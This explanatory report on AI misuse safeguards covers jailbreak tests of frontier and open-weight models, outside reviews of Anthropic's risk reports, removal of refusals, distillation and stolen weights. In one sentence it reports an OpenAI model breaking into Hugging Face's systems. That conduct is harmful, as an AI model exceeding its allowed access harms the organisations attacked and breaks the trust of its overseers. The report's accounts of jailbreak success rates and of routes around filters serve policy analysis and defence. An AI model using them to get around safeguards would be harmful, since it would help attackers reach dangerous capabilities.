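But test results like these don't amount to an argument about risk. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Anthropic's "low" are both vague, but Anthropic's February argument at least contains a chain of claims that critics can dispute, such as how many answers a novice needs or how long a jailbreak stays open. It is harder to tell which assumption would have to be wrong for OpenAI's conclusion to fail.

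Google's framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical level. This requirement may make Google's staff more careful, but outsiders can check a safety case only if they can read it. They have some reason to want to check, because FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found it easier to get harmful answers from Google's models than from OpenAI's.

SpaceXAI would have a harder case to make, at least outside biology, because FAR.AI found its Grok 4.5 even cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini.

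### What outside reviewers can see

Thezvi reads the August report as showing that UK AISI, a government tester, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other search methods. This is a strong argument for government testing. It also weakens the February argument, which relied partly on how few universal jailbreaks the searches had found.

CAISI, the American testing body, has also examined Anthropic's safeguards, but the source for its researchers' praise of those on Fable 5 is Anthropic's own announcement, so readers have to trust the company's summary. Both institutes can show how hard a safeguard is to beat. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on who the attackers are and what society will tolerate, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

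METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models, but not the risk report's sections on weapons. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude automating research was very low. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. When Anthropic revised the report, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on how the two differed.

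Anthropic had called the risks from automated research and from weapons "very low". METR, an outside reviewer, looked closely at the argument about automated research and found it inadequate. This doesn't mean that the risk from automated research was high, and the finding doesn't carry over directly to weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it had not done so for the August one.

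METR's second review drew on less material than its first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but changed none of its conclusions. The right of veto still matters, because readers can't know about a review that a company has blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

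One of Anthropic's own models had the widest access of any reviewer of that section. According to The Next Web, the company let an instance of Mythos 5 read internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it what the draft misrepresented or left out. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model disclosed its conflict of interest and found the section largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that the company could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

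A model that Anthropic trains can't replace an independent reviewer. But the model's criticisms depended on comparing the report with the company's internal records, which a reviewer who has only the report can't do.

Even an expert who read the February argument closely would have had little chance of finding the contractor gap, because Anthropic itself hadn't thought of the contractor platforms as a risk. The expert could have questioned the assumption about short conversations or asked for repair times. To find the gap, an auditor would have needed a list of every system that could reach the model, compiled from technical records rather than from the safety case, and permission to send test prompts through each one.

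Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting that much access, since a list of unfiltered routes would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic left a section on its safeguards out of the public February report on public safety grounds. This risk justifies vetting auditors and keeping some of their findings confidential, but not limiting them to the company's own description of its safeguards. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could catch a gap like this one if the auditors can test live systems, but probably not if they only review documents.

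## How much do safeguards on one model help when other models lack them?

A filter on Claude doesn't restrict Grok, so someone Claude refuses can put the same request to another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it privately. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what follows a refusal as a race in which the attacker keeps trying models until they find one that complies, settle for something less harmful, or draw a security team's attention.

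If switching models took no money or effort, an attacker's chance of getting help with a task would be their chance with the least protected model that can do it. Claude's filters, which FAR.AI's attacks never got past, would then protect nobody as long as getting past Grok's cost $58. This substitution argument is hard to dispute for tasks that many models can do. For example, weaker models could also find the flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find.

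### When switching has a price

Safeguards on the best-protected models help more when those models can do things the others can't. In July 2026, two government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its open-weight release. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models, tested with their filters off, achieved it in 20 on average. Someone who needed that ability in July would have been much worse off with K3.

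Switching between models can also expose an attacker. Suppose each hosted service independently has a 10% chance of detecting an attacker who uses it. If the attacker tries five services, the chance that at least one detects them is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But no provider monitors an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine, and running one can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

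Criminals' behaviour suggests that some switch to models with weaker safeguards and some don't. The group linked to ShinyHunters stole keys to hosted models even though it could have downloaded an open one. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks last autumn used a hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

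Safeguards can delay attackers even if they eventually get an equivalent model. UK AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". It expects the buffer to run out, because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, the members of Glasswing. Less than five months later, anyone could download Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anthropic researchers found the two models similarly good at building complete attacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Restricting access therefore gave Glasswing's members a few months to search their software for vulnerabilities before outsiders had a comparable tool.

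The delay gained from safeguards on one model is useful only if fixes reach the people who need them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks on six releases from them, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so a slow update gives them time to exploit it. In biology, a few months' delay probably helps less, since developing a vaccine or a better way to detect outbreaks takes much longer than updating a browser.

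### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm that one developer's model adds, given the models others already offer. Absolute risk is the harm that would follow if every developer behaved the same way. A model can look safe when judged by marginal risk but unsafe when judged by absolute risk.

The numbers in this example are invented. Five companies have equally capable models. If all five have good safeguards, attackers using AI cause 10 deaths a year. If even one company has none, the attackers all use its model and cause 200. Society will accept at most 50.

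| Models without safeguards | Deaths a year | Added by the latest model to drop its safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 200 | 190 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 |

Suppose four companies have already dropped their safeguards. The fifth can drop its safeguards without adding any deaths, so its marginal risk is zero. But its absolute risk is 200 deaths, four times the limit. Each of the other four can then use the same excuse for not restoring its safeguards, because doing so would save nobody while the rest have none. Only the last company to restore its safeguards would prevent the 190 deaths.

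Real models aren't perfect substitutes, and some attackers won't look beyond the one they know, so a company that acts alone usually prevents some misuse. But the example shows why marginal risk is a poor basis for an industry-wide rule. It is a better guide for a company deciding about one release, since the company controls only its own model. Even then, every release becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged.

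Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry concern absolute risk, while OpenAI and Google look at marginal risk when they take competitors' models into account. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks also measures marginal risk, so the release of GLM-5.3 could have immediately lowered the rating of some Fable jailbreaks.

### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for safeguards, because people who download them get the trained refusals but not the developer's filters. The refusals are also cheap to remove, at a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3 according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*. An attacker may not need to remove them. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which develops Claude,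 competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison.

A summary of Davies's talk on UK AISI's testing says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That ratio depends heavily on which closed models are compared, since UK AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well-defended closed ones. But the ratio understates the practical difference, because someone only has to remove an open model's safeguards once.

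Some open-weight models refuse openly malicious requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most such requests in cybersecurity, even when testers used public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten long exploit-building tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so it is at least as easy to misuse as these results suggest.

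### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI and UK AISI published the following estimates in 2026.

| What the test covers | Published | Open models' lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months |
| Specific cyber skills (UK AISI) | July | 4 months |
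| Long attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | July | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability overall (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It is less certain of its figure for long attacks because that figure comes from only a few simulated networks.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Public tests may understate the lag because developers can tune a model to them, or their questions may end up in the training data. A model's rank on one task can also mislead about its ability at another. In July, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*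 (2026), but fell well short of the leading models at building exploits.

The gap on one dangerous task can also be much smaller than the average lag. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Attackers can therefore now download roughly the ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 is still not shown to be level with the frontier, because Anthropic has released stronger models since April.

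None of these estimates measures the gap in biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies have adopted them for ordinary work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures from the House committees' November report. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

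Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are little help in counting how many others do the same. The committees' detailed evidence comes from a few companies, so it can't establish a national share.

These figures show how hard it would be to withdraw an open model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Even if every legitimate business switched, attackers could keep their copies. The figures don't measure how many people misuse the models, and a use such as a chatbot that helps people rebook a holiday isn't a weapons risk.

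The Republican chairs who led the investigation want American companies to produce competitive open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but people could run a downloaded American model without its developer's filters, just as they can with a Chinese one.

### What developers can build into the weights

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard than refusal training. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable material and more computing power than removing refusals does.

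*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological threats. On fill-in-the-blank questions, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was nearly unaffected. The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on fill-in-the-blank ones. On average, filtering was more resistant to one kind of automated prompt attack.

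These are good results, but they come from a test of knowledge, and a model that fails the test may still be able to help with a project. A capable model might also work from documents that the user supplies, even if its training data left the subject out. UK AISI said in its trends report that it was still unclear how precise and effective filtering could be in practice. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated attacker could plausibly undo its data removal.

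Filtering looks less promising for cyberattacks, because they mostly require the skills of a good programmer. It also depends on the developer wanting to leave those skills out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

### The case for open release

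Open weights have advantages, some of which help with safety. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A business can adapt the model to its work and keep using it after the developer stops offering it, whereas Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days in June. Researchers can study the model's internal workings without the developer's permission. Open models can also cost less. On cyber tasks that both models reliably solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

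Open models can also help defenders when closed models refuse their requests or the models' developers won't vet them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

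So far, the public evidence of harm is weaker than the test results might suggest. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who said in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, and it is a fair challenge to predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and an attacker running a private copy leaves no record with the developer, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

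The case for releasing a model's weights is strongest when the model adds little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability, because the release can't be undone. Zhipu partly recognised this by giving selected security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights. Two weeks' notice is better than none, but it is very little time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users.

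### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Someone who steals a closed model's weights also avoids its filters, and gets the newest abilities without waiting months. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that Mythos Preview greatly increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. Anthropic doesn't design its security to stop national governments, which are among the most likely to try.

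A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains another model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers did this through fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where the requests came from. The committees that opened an inquiry in April warned that the copies lacked the original models' safeguards.

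When a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, a misuse filter can keep weapons answers out of the training data. But the filter will probably allow thousands of harmless questions about programming or mathematics, and the answers can still make the new model more capable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploits. If so, distillation passes on common skills more easily than rare ones, and a developer that wants the rare ones has to train for them itself, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.
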